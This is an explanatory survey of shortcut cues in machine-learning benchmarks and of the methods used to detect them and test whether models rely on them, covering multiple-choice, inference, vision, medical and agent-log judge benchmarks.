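A high choices-only score does not show how the model chose. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) investigated this by giving 12 models only the options from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA and reading some of the reasoning the models wrote before answering. All 12 models beat guessing, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC.

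Some of the reasoning was as shallow as critics had feared. One ARC question asks which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only object that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

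More often, the models used knowledge or inference. They rejected options that were false regardless of the question, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass, or picked ones that were true. They also tried to infer the missing question. When they did this on ARC, the inferred question matched the original in 83% of the cases where they chose the correct option and 9% of the cases where they chose a wrong one. The models used shallow cues more often when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly.

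Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because a model can leave out what determined its answer. In one check, the researchers planted cues in the options, such as duplicates, and the models mentioned them in their reasoning. The researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training, although no guessed question matched an original word for word.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for questions that models can answer from the options alone. Three leading models of 2025 see only the options, choose an answer and guess the question. If the majority choose correctly, another model judges whether the guessed question matches the real one, and BenchMarker counts a shortcut only if it doesn't. The judging model agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, while always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed 64% of the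 time.

By this standard, shortcuts are much less common than choices-only accuracy suggests. The models could answer 83% of a sample of TruthfulQA questions from the options alone, but BenchMarker counted only 6% of the sample as having shortcuts. (Chandak and colleagues' 83% is a separate measurement that happens to match.) The shortcut rate was 12% for both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, 31% for HellaSwag and 34% for GoldenSwag.

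Models did not generally score higher on questions with shortcuts either. Ten models averaged 77% on these questions and 77% on the rest, and removing them left the models' ranking unchanged. SuperGPQA was an exception, where models averaged 53% on the questions with shortcuts and 47% on the others. Badly written questions had a larger effect. Models averaged 75% on questions that broke at least two of 19 rules for writing exams, compared with 83% on the rest, and removing the badly written questions moved some models by up to two places in the ranking.

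BenchMarker can miss surface cues, so its 6% for TruthfulQA does not measure the share of questions that contain them. Many TruthfulQA answers repeat most of the question ("The largest animal in Loch Ness is probably..."), so a model can easily guess the question, and BenchMarker then doesn't count a shortcut even if the answer also has a telltale hedge or negation. The six-feature classifier can't guess questions, yet it still did much better than chance. BenchMarker can also count a shortcut where the model used knowledge, if the model knows that an option is true but guesses the wrong question.

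### An exam for judges

Newer models can get even more from the options. Ovcharov tested 18 of them in August and November 2026 on an exam for Ukrainian judges, which has 11,990 questions with four options each. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first is a phrase from the civil code, so someone who knows the code can reject the second without seeing the question.

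Ovcharov first tried to remove such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each one eight times from the options alone, with the options in random orders, and Ovcharov dropped those that it got right five times or more. Haiku scored only 20.4% on the 8,128 questions that remained. Other models did much better on the same questions:

| Model | Options only | Expected from position habit | Difference |
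|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |

The middle column corrects for a model's preference for certain positions. Llama 3.1 8B chose option A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions, so it scored above 25% without using the content of the options. To calculate a model's expected score, Ovcharov multiplied the share of its answers at each position by the share of correct answers at that position, then added the four results. The 14 models other than the top four exceeded their expected scores by at most 3.1 points.

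Simple cues don't explain the top scores. Before the filtering, always choosing the longest option scored 27.8%, and searching the text of Ukrainian laws for the options scored 12.8%. Memorisation was a more serious possibility, because the exam had been online since July 2024. Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each question in a sample and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they may have seen some of the exam. But they were no better at answering those questions from the options alone. The strongest models most likely score well because they know enough law to recognise a plausible legal statement.

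Accuracy without the question also depends on the form of the options. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each scored 22.8%, slightly below chance, when given only the options from 1,655 Swiss law questions in the LEXam benchmark. Those options are references to statements in the question, such as "i and iii", and mean nothing without it.

### Taking the options away

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the evaluated model gets only the question, without the options, and writes a free-form answer. A second model then gets the question, that answer and the benchmark's correct answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is easier than grading an answer without a reference, because the second model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

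They compared several ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B on difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. A program can check free answers to these problems reliably, so they measured how well each method agreed with the program. They used Scott's π, which resembles Cohen's κ in being 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Grading method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Choose from all the options | 0.26 |
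| Judge each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grades the free answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matches the free answer to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the free answer to the reference | 0.98 |

Most of the disagreements for ordinary multiple choice came from problems that the model got right with options and wrong without them. Shortcuts are one possible reason, but a model may also correct a small calculation error when its result isn't among the options. The low π shows that choosing an answer is a different task from producing one, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from shortcuts.

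On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, recent matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. The evaluated models ranked differently under answer matching than under multiple choice. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options.

The method doesn't suit the many questions that are too vague without their options or have several correct answers. Human annotators judged only 493 of 800 preselected MMLU-Pro questions and 126 of 198 GPQA-Diamond questions suitable, and these were disproportionately in science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get the matcher to accept a vague answer or a list of several answers.

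*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) keeps the options but makes elimination harder. It combines several questions about the same text into one task with a shared list of options, so five questions with four options each share a list of 20. Accuracy should fall for a model that relied on rejecting three poor alternatives, but not for one that recognises the correct answers. On QuALITY, a reading test, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 70.4% to 46.7% for the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B. With a longer list whose wrong options all came from unrelated texts, the models did at least as well as on the original format, so the length of the list did not cause the drop.

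Pooling does not remove differences in style between correct and wrong options. If correct answers are usually longer, a model can still narrow the 20 options down to the five longest, and then only has to match those five to their questions.

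## Can a benchmark that passes still contain shortcuts?

A benchmark can pass an audit and still contain shortcuts. When an audit classifier does no better than guessing, this shows only that one kind of classifier, trained on a certain amount of data, found no shortcut in one part of the input. A shortcut could still exist in a part the classifier wasn't given, in a pattern too complex for it to learn, or in too few examples to affect its score.

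### Cues that need both halves

Suppose that each example in a benchmark has a premise and a hypothesis, and that careless formatting left some sentences without a final full stop. The four combinations are equally common:

| Full stop after the premise | Full stop after the hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no |

The label is "yes" when exactly one of the two sentences ends with a full stop (an exclusive-or). Half of the examples with a full stop after the premise have the label "yes", and so do half of those without one. A classifier that sees only the premise therefore gets 50% accuracy, and so does one that sees only the hypothesis. A rule that checks both sentences for a full stop is always right, so the two checks together provide 1 bit of information about the label, although each alone provides none.

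An audit classifier may miss the rule even if its features include both marks. A logistic regression gives each feature a fixed weight, but here a full stop after the hypothesis points to "yes" if the premise has none and to "no" if it has one. These effects cancel out, so the regression learns weights of zero and performs at chance. To detect the rule, it would need a third feature that records whether the two marks differ.

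Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built two datasets of this kind from SNLI. For one, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Each hypothesis then occurs equally often with all three labels, so it doesn't help predict the label, but a model can copy the label from the premise.

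A premise-only classifier would expose that trick at once, so in the other dataset they split the answer between the sentences. They added one of three code words (A, C or E) to the premise and another (B, D or F) to the hypothesis:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
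| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. This is exclusive-or with three labels instead of two.

Nobody would build a real benchmark this way, so Feng and colleagues also looked for cues of this type in the original SNLI. Their BERT-based hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the 29.9% of examples it had previously missed, which an auditor would have called "hard".

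One of those examples has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying". The classifier wrongly predicted entailment from the hypothesis alone. When the noun "camera" was added, it correctly predicted contradiction, and the most similar training examples were about children smiling at a camera. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a person. That is debatable, since someone who knew that a caption ended in "camera" might also guess that the boy was smiling. A hypothesis-only audit could not have found this pattern, whether or not it is a shortcut.

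Patterns that combine both parts of the input are common in benchmarks of questions about pictures. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched for them in one large benchmark, VQA v2. They reduced each example to the words in the question, the objects that an image-recognition program found in the photograph, and the answer. They then used a data-mining program to find combinations of words and objects that often came with the same answer. One rule predicts "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training examples it applied to and 99% of 291 new ones. It fails when the question is what sport the field in the background is for and the answer is soccer.

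About 90% of the program's 1.12 million rules combine words with objects. These are easier to detect than the full stops, since a racket makes "tennis" more likely whatever the question is, but a question-only audit would still miss much of their predictive power. A classifier built from the rules scored 42.3%, about the same as a question-only neural network (44.1%), but it mostly used word-object combinations, which were not available to the network. The search also misses shortcuts that depend on word order, the positions of objects or anything the image-recognition program cannot label.

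### Weak classifiers, small datasets and rare cues

The SWAG benchmark passed an audit that turned out to be too weak. A model reads a video caption and chooses which of four endings comes next. The correct ending usually comes from the video's next caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) trained four small classifiers to jointly spot the machine-written endings by their style, including length and word choice. They repeatedly replaced the endings that were easiest to spot until the classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance.

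BERT appeared soon afterwards. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned it on SWAG's endings without the captions, and it chose the correct ending 74.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from common sense, because a few wrong endings are absurd in any context, such as riding a horse using a hose. But BERT still scored 60.4% when they also shuffled the words in each ending, so the vocabulary must have provided much of the cue.

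They then repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier. Its accuracy on endings from SWAG's original language model levelled off at about 75%, because BERT could recognise nearly everything that model wrote, leaving few harder endings to swap in. On endings from GPT, a better language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. BERT scored only 47.3% on the new benchmark, HellaSwag, even with the context. In 2025, however, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which picked the right ending 87% of the time without the context. The same benchmark may therefore pass one audit and fail a later one that uses a stronger classifier.

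A capable classifier can also miss shortcuts because it has too few training examples. With the captions included, BERT passed 59% on SWAG after 64 examples, but needed at least 16,000 to approach human accuracy. An auditor can check for this by training on a quarter, a half and then all of the data. If the score is still rising, the classifier would probably find more with a larger dataset.

Rare cues barely affect an overall score. Suppose an odd character appears in 20 of the 1,000 items in a benchmark with two equally common labels, always with the same label. A classifier that uses this cue and guesses on the rest will average 51%, which is one point above chance and within the standard error of 1.6 points. The auditor could find the cue only by testing it on the items that contain it, as Poliak and colleagues did when they found that every item containing "nobody" was labeled a contradiction.

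A cue this rare can't inflate a benchmark's average by much either, so missing it often does little harm. Rare cues matter more in training data. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports experiments that added a pattern to a few training images from one class. In some experiments, one altered image among 60,000 was enough for the network to learn a measurable association between the pattern and the class.

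### Scoring the recorded attributes

Feng and colleagues compare an audit to testing a hypothesis, in which the auditor guesses how a solver might cheat and checks the guess. They think listing every possible cheat is infeasible. Several methods therefore try to find cues the auditor has not thought of.

Medical datasets often record dozens of facts about each case, such as the patient's age and the clinic. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, introduced G-AUDIT, which scores every recorded attribute as a possible shortcut. For inputs *X*, labels *Y* and an attribute *A*, it works as follows:

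1. Measure the attribute's utility, which is how much it helps to predict the label. This is the mutual information H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*), the drop in uncertainty about the label once the attribute is known, with a correction for chance.
2. Measure its detectability, which is how well a model can read it from the raw input. A model learns to predict *A* from *X* and makes predictions, *Â*, for examples that it did not train on. The detectability is the mutual information between *A* and *Â*.
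3. Rank the attributes by both scores, and ask an expert whether the highest are legitimate evidence.

An attribute can be a shortcut only if it predicts the label and a classifier can detect it in the input. A billing code might predict a disease perfectly, but an image classifier can't use it if it leaves no trace in the image. An attribute that is easy to see but unrelated to the label doesn't help the classifier either.

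The second step can mislead if most of the malignant images come from one year, because a model could appear to read the year from an image when it has only recognised the disease. When the label causes the input, as a disease affects how an image looks, Drenkow and colleagues therefore train a separate model for each label. Recognising malignancy doesn't help a model guess the year when all its images are malignant.

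They applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with the task of telling malignant ones from benign ones:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
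| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's dimensions rank highest, although an audit for bias would normally start with age, sex and skin colour. The model could predict an image's original height and width even though every image had been resized to the same shape. The year and dimensions are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic, which leave other traces in a picture. Skin colour ranks lower because it has no utility here, though it is fairly easy to detect. Age has some utility but is hard to detect.

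A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so Drenkow and colleagues also estimated how much such a cue could hurt a classifier's performance. They added an artificial, fully visible mark to the images, made it as useful as the real attributes, and trained a classifier. When they reversed the link between mark and label in the test images, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly a worst case, because a real cue is harder to see and its link to the label seldom reverses completely.

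G-AUDIT can only score recorded attributes. In a set of X-rays, it would flag the hospital if the hospital were recorded, but it would miss an unrecorded metal token that appeared on only some scans. It also scores attributes one at a time. If the label were the exclusive-or of two attributes, each would have a utility of zero, and G-AUDIT would rank both as harmless. Drenkow and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that any attribute related to the label shares information with it.

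### Sorting a model's explanations

If nobody recorded the cue, a researcher can train a model on the dataset and look for signs of what it learned. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, did this with PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They studied a neural network and an older type of image classifier based on Fisher vectors, both of which had high test accuracy.

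For each photograph, the researchers computed an explanation map, which gives every pixel a score so that the scores add up to the classifier's output. The neural network's map for one horse picture highlighted the horse and rider. The older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed. The researchers confirmed that the older classifier was using the tag by editing pictures. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

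Nobody can study thousands of maps one by one, so they developed a method called SpRAy to sort them:

1. Compute a map for every image in a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Estimate how many distinct groups there are, and show them to a person.

The older classifier's horse maps fell into four groups. In one group, the classifier had used the horse and rider, and in another, the hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it had used the source tag, which sits in different places in portrait and landscape pictures.

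SpRAy also found a cue that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by eye. The neural network accepted only square images, so software added borders to make the others square. Aeroplane pictures usually had plain blue sky at the edges, which produced a smooth blue border, and the network had learned to use this border to identify aeroplanes. An audit of the original files might have missed this cue because the software created part of it afterwards.

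The method can only reveal a shortcut that the model has learned. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures hardly affected the neural network, so auditing only that network would not have revealed the tag. The groups also depend on where the important pixels are, so a cue that covers the whole image, such as its sharpness, might not form its own group.

### Thirteen hours with ImageNet

ImageNet's standard version has 1,000 classes, and a cue may appear in only a small part of one. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all of them by breaking each class's score into parts. Just before its final step, their classifier describes an image with 2,048 numbers. The score for "hummingbird" is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. Neuhaus and colleagues took the weighted numbers for all the hummingbird pictures in the training set and applied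 principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Each direction, or component, makes its own contribution to the score:

score = constant + contribution of component 1 + contribution of component 2 + ...

Component 2 for hummingbirds turned out to be a bird feeder, which was fully visible in 15% of the training pictures.

To find out what a component represents, they looked at the five training images where its contribution was largest. They also started with a plain grey image and changed it step by step to increase that contribution. For the feeder component, this produced an image with a feeder and no bird. Generating images this way requires a classifier trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because with an ordinary classifier the result looks like noise.

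A person then checked ten components per class. They marked a component as spurious if the generated image and the five pictures all showed something other than the class, and if heatmaps confirmed that the classifier responded to it. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person then removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes, including graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus plants for koalas.

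Neuhaus and colleagues checked some of these against real photographs that contained the feature but not the class. Four classifiers labelled pictures of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird". Some of these pictures showed bees on the feeder, even though ImageNet has a class for bees. The cue therefore also misleads classifiers other than the one they used for the search.

The number 322 depends on the search method. An earlier project examined the five most important single neurons for each class and reported more spurious features, 630 in 357 classes, because it did not require a feature to trigger the class on its own. It still missed the bird feeder, since its five hummingbird neurons all responded to similar pictures. The newer search probably missed some features too, because it covered ten components per class and relied on a person to recognise the cue in a handful of images.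 This is easy for a feeder but much harder for a slight difference in contrast.

### Groups of examples with high error

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a model's mistakes, which works for text as well as images. If a bird classifier relies on the background, its errors will be concentrated among waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. A researcher who groups similar errors may notice what each group has in common.

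An accurate model makes few errors to study, so many of these methods use a deliberately limited one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes versions that use a small network and others that group a network's outputs early in training, before it has learned much besides the shortcut. They all assume the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended signal. This is often true, but the survey notes that models sometimes rely on shortcuts that are no easier to learn.

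These methods also need examples in which the cue fails. A background that matched the bird in every picture would cause no errors, so the methods would miss the worst shortcuts. A high number of errors in a group can also have other causes, such as blurred or wrongly labelled pictures.

### Language models that propose cues

After errors are grouped, someone still has to work out what the examples in each group share. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, look for patterns first. They show a language model batches of examples without their labels and ask for surface patterns that the task does not logically require. For each pattern, the model writes a description and a line of code that returns "true" or "false" for any example. A second language model checks that the code matches the description, and their program merges duplicate patterns.

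The program then uses ordinary statistics to find which patterns predict a label. It runs each line of code on 5,000 examples and computes an odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. In MultiNLI, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. A pattern has to pass a significance test, with a correction for the number of patterns tested, and then pass again on examples the program had set aside.

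On MultiNLI, the procedure kept ten patterns. The 2018 audits had already identified negation in the hypothesis and the hypothesis's length. Other patterns require both sentences. Three measure how many words the sentences share, and one is true if the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". That last pattern has an odds ratio of 10.01, and a hypothesis-only classifier could detect only the "never" or "no".

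Ravuru and Srivastava also compared the method with simple word counts on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Earlier researchers had found that classifiers treat mentions of certain groups as a sign of toxicity, and the dataset has annotations for eight such groups. In the word counts, the ten words most strongly associated with the labels were all insults. The language model's patterns covered six of the eight groups without access to the annotations, missing "male" and "female".

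A strong statistical link to the label can come from a shortcut or from the intended signal. In each of two collections of film reviews, the method found ten patterns strongly linked to the label, but these were words that express an opinion, which is what the task is about. One of the method's optional filters can cause the opposite error. It discards patterns that cover most of a label's examples, on the assumption that they define the label, so it could miss a shortcut as widespread as the long answers in HaluEval QA.

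Each pattern must also be written as a line of code. This works for word counts, lengths and formatting, but usually not for differences in topic or tone. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search on the six parts of RewardBench2, a benchmark of better and worse answers from language models. In the part about safety, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 proposed patterns passed the tests. They point out that this part may have no surface cues or may have cues that their rules can't express, and the search alone can't show which.

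## Does a model use a shortcut because it is there?

An audit can show that a benchmark contains a cue, but not that a given model uses it. To find that out, a researcher has to run an experiment on the model.

One method is to write conflict examples, where the cue and the intended signal point to different answers, and see which one the model follows. Another is to make a paired edit, changing the cue in an existing item but not the correct answer, and see whether the model's answer changes.

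### Conflict examples in language inference

The hypothesis-only audits of 2018 showed that inference datasets contained cues. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models followed cues that depend on both sentences. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI answered "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reused material from the premise. Their test set, HANS, targets three versions of this rule:

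| The rule predicts entailment if the hypothesis... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| is a grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

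These rules usually work on MultiNLI. In its training set, 2,158 examples fit the first rule and only 261 contradict it.

Half of the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS are conflict examples like those above, and in the other half the hypothesis does follow. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, and all four labeled almost every pair in HANS as entailment. Their accuracy on the conflict examples was mostly below 10%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so accuracy this low suggests that the models were consistently following a wrong rule. BERT got 0% right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge."

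Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, so the sentences were fairly hard for people too. But the workers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so they don't seem to have been following the three rules.

The models could learn not to use the rules. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs with the same structures as those in HANS to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. But such training can create a new shortcut. In one experiment, the added pairs included passive premises with hypotheses that did not follow from them, but none with hypotheses that did. BERT then got 0% right on passive premises whose hypotheses did follow, probably because it had learned to treat a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

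Stronger language models relied less on the three rules. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested two OpenAI models for this reliance, using four kinds of prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo's lowest accuracy on any group of examples was 9.3%, while GPT-4's was 61.3%.

### The same warrants with opposite answers

A researcher can also balance a cue so that it points to each label equally often. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) did this for a task in which a model gets a claim and a reason and chooses the warrant, the assumption that connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

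BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. But its best run with only the two warrants as input scored 71%. Part of the shortcut was the word "not". It occurred in only one of the two warrants in 64% of the items, and that warrant was the correct choice in 61% of those items.

If the claim is changed to "Google is a harmful monopoly", the other warrant becomes correct. Niven and Kao therefore added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the answer reversed. Each pair of warrants appears twice with opposite answers, so any rule based only on the warrants scores exactly 50%. BERT averaged 50% on this balanced test, and its best run scored 53%. Niven and Kao concluded that it had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The 71% score alone could not have shown this, because a model that can use cues in the warrants might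 still use the whole argument when it is available.

### Using a cue without needing it

Recent language models can follow cues and also do the task without them. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight models on inference items that they could not have seen in training. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some without its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. After volunteers checked the labels, 168 items of the first kind and 148 of the second remained. All eight models scored at least 93% on the items without cues.

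The researchers then deleted words and measured how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

*R* = 100 × (edited accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

For example, if chance is 33% and a model's accuracy falls from 93% to 63%, the model keeps half of its advantage. The ranges below cover all the models tested:

| Words deleted | Kept on MultiNLI-style items | Kept on items without cues |
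|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Deleting the nouns leaves words such as "not" and "never" in place, and every model kept more of its advantage on the items with cues than on the items without them. The second deletion removes those words, and the difference reverses. The models therefore use the cues when little other information is left. This doesn't show that they rely on the cues in intact sentences, where they can make the inference properly. The items with and without cues also differ in other ways, such as the length of the hypotheses.

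A model may also follow a cue in one task and ignore it in another. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, asked models to judge recordings of speech while giving them a deliberately wrong label in the prompt. They counted how often a model repeated the wrong label and corrected for chance:

corrected follow rate = max(0, (follow rate − 1/(*K* − 1)) / (1 − 1/(*K* − 1)))

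*K* is the number of possible labels. With eight emotions, a model that picks one of the seven incorrect ones at random repeats the supplied label 14% of the time, so correcting for chance lowers a follow rate of 68% to 63%.

When the prompt included a wrong emotion label, Gemini 3 Flash repeated it for 58% to 85% of the recordings, depending on where the label appeared. It never repeated a wrong language label. From the audio alone, it identified the emotion correctly 47% of the time and the language every time. A likely reason for the difference is that the model is worse at recognizing emotion than language, and following a supplied label isn't obviously a mistake for a model that is usually wrong without one.

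### The faulty step in an agent's log

When an AI agent fails at a long task, developers often ask a language model, called a judge, to find the step that caused the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined three benchmarks for these judges.

*Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers replayed the successful start of a run exactly and then injected an error, so they know which step is faulty. Xu and Gao studied 311 logs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game about household tasks. Each log has 30 steps and one injected error. In one log, the agent is looking for a book and finds another empty drawer at step 7. At step 8 it reasons that the book "has been accounted for" and goes to the sofa to put it down. The intended way to find the error is to compare step 8 with the earlier steps.

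Xu and Gao propose four tests of whether a judge's score reflects this kind of comparison:

1. Input restriction is a shortcut audit. A classifier gives every step a score *s* from that step's text *x*ₜ, its position *t* and the number of steps *T*. It then picks the step with the highest score: *Ŷ* = argmaxₜ *s*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *T*). It cannot check one step's content against another's.
2. Cue following is a paired edit. Let *f*(*X*) be the step that the judge names in log *X*, *c*(*X*) the step the cue points to, and *τ* an edit that moves the cue but not the error. Among logs where the judge first chose *c*(*X*) and the edit moved the cue, the follow rate is Pr[*f*(*τ*(*X*)) = *c*(*τ*(*X*))]. The researchers also record how much the judge's accuracy changes.
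3. Residual accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the logs that the limited classifier gets wrong. If *G* is the share of all logs that only the judge gets right, and *L* is the share that only the classifier gets right, the judge's accuracy minus the classifier's is *G* − *L*.
4. Aggregation recalculates the scores with a different mix of failures or a different metric, to see whether the ranking changes.

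On ALFAgent, the one-step classifier found the error in all 311 logs, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8%, Claude Sonnet 5 57.2% and o3 56.3%. The classifier was a logistic regression on words and pairs of words, tested on tasks outside its training data. It needed only the agent's written reasoning at each step, and without it, its accuracy fell to 21.2%. Some faulty steps contain stock phrases such as "Repetitive loop", but the classifier still found 98.4% of the errors after the researchers deleted these phrases and retrained it.

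ALFAgent's logs also have a cue that requires no reading. In 310 of the 311 logs, the written reasoning stops at the faulty step, apparently because the benchmark's software stopped recording it when the run resumed after the injection. Choosing the last step with reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time. This cue explains only part of the problem, because a one-step classifier still found 95.2% of the errors in logs from another agent, smolagents, where the reasoning nearly always continues to the end.

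The classifier may succeed by using legitimate cues. In one log, the agent can't find a cellphone and decides to use a CD instead, reasoning that it is much the same kind of object. A careful reader could spot that mistake from the step alone. Xu and Gao note that their tests can't distinguish such plain mistakes from traces of the injection process.

### Moving the point where the reasoning stops

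To see whether judges used the end of the reasoning as a cue, Xu and Gao filled in the empty reasoning fields after the error. A language model wrote a plausible purpose for each of the agent's later actions, so the reasoning now continued to step 30. The error stayed where it was. They tested existing models and also two small ones that they had fine-tuned on ALFAgent's labels, with two training runs each:

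| Judge | Original logs | Reasoning added | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.4% | 46.9% | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7%, 99.7% | 64.0%, 68.8% | −35.7, −30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100.0%, 99.7% | 2.3%, 0.6% | −97.7, −99.0 |
| One-step classifier | 100.0% | 91.0% | −9.0 |

On the original logs, the fine-tuned judges scored about 41 points higher than GPT-4.1, so a leaderboard would have ranked them far ahead even though they had learned to depend on a flaw in how the benchmark was made. The one-step classifier can't detect where the reasoning stops, so its nine-point loss must come from the added text itself. The fine-tuned judges lost much more than nine points.

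A second experiment supports this. The researchers added the same generic sentence to every empty field after the error, which again moved the end of the reasoning, and the fine-tuned judges lost between 1.3 and 59.2 points. The researchers also tested two fine-tuned judges with the sentence added to the steps before the error, which left the end of the reasoning in place, and neither judge lost any points.

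The follow rate alone would not have shown this. With the task-related reasoning in place, at most 8.4% of a fine-tuned judge's answers moved to step 30, where the reasoning now ended. Many of the smaller model's answers went to step 29 instead. A model can depend on a cue without following it exactly, so the change in accuracy matters too.

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had made 361 correct choices at the original end of the reasoning, and none of these choices moved to step 30. They also seem to ignore some of the wording cues. In the 53 logs where the faulty step contains an announcement or denial of a loop, GPT-4.1 found only 15% of the errors, compared with 68% in the other logs. These judges needed the reasoning, since GPT-4.1 scored 15.1% without it, but they apparently used it differently from the classifier.

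### When the mix of failures decides the ranking

Residual accuracy can't be measured when the classifier is always right, as on ALFAgent. It is more useful on the 168 video-agent logs in *Who&When Pro* from the DeepVideoDiscovery system. Always guessing the final step finds the error in 123 of them. GPT-4.1 finds 27 of the remaining 45 errors, a residual accuracy of 60%. But it misses 39 of the errors that the guess finds, so its overall accuracy is 7.1 percentage points lower than the guess's (27/168 − 39/168).

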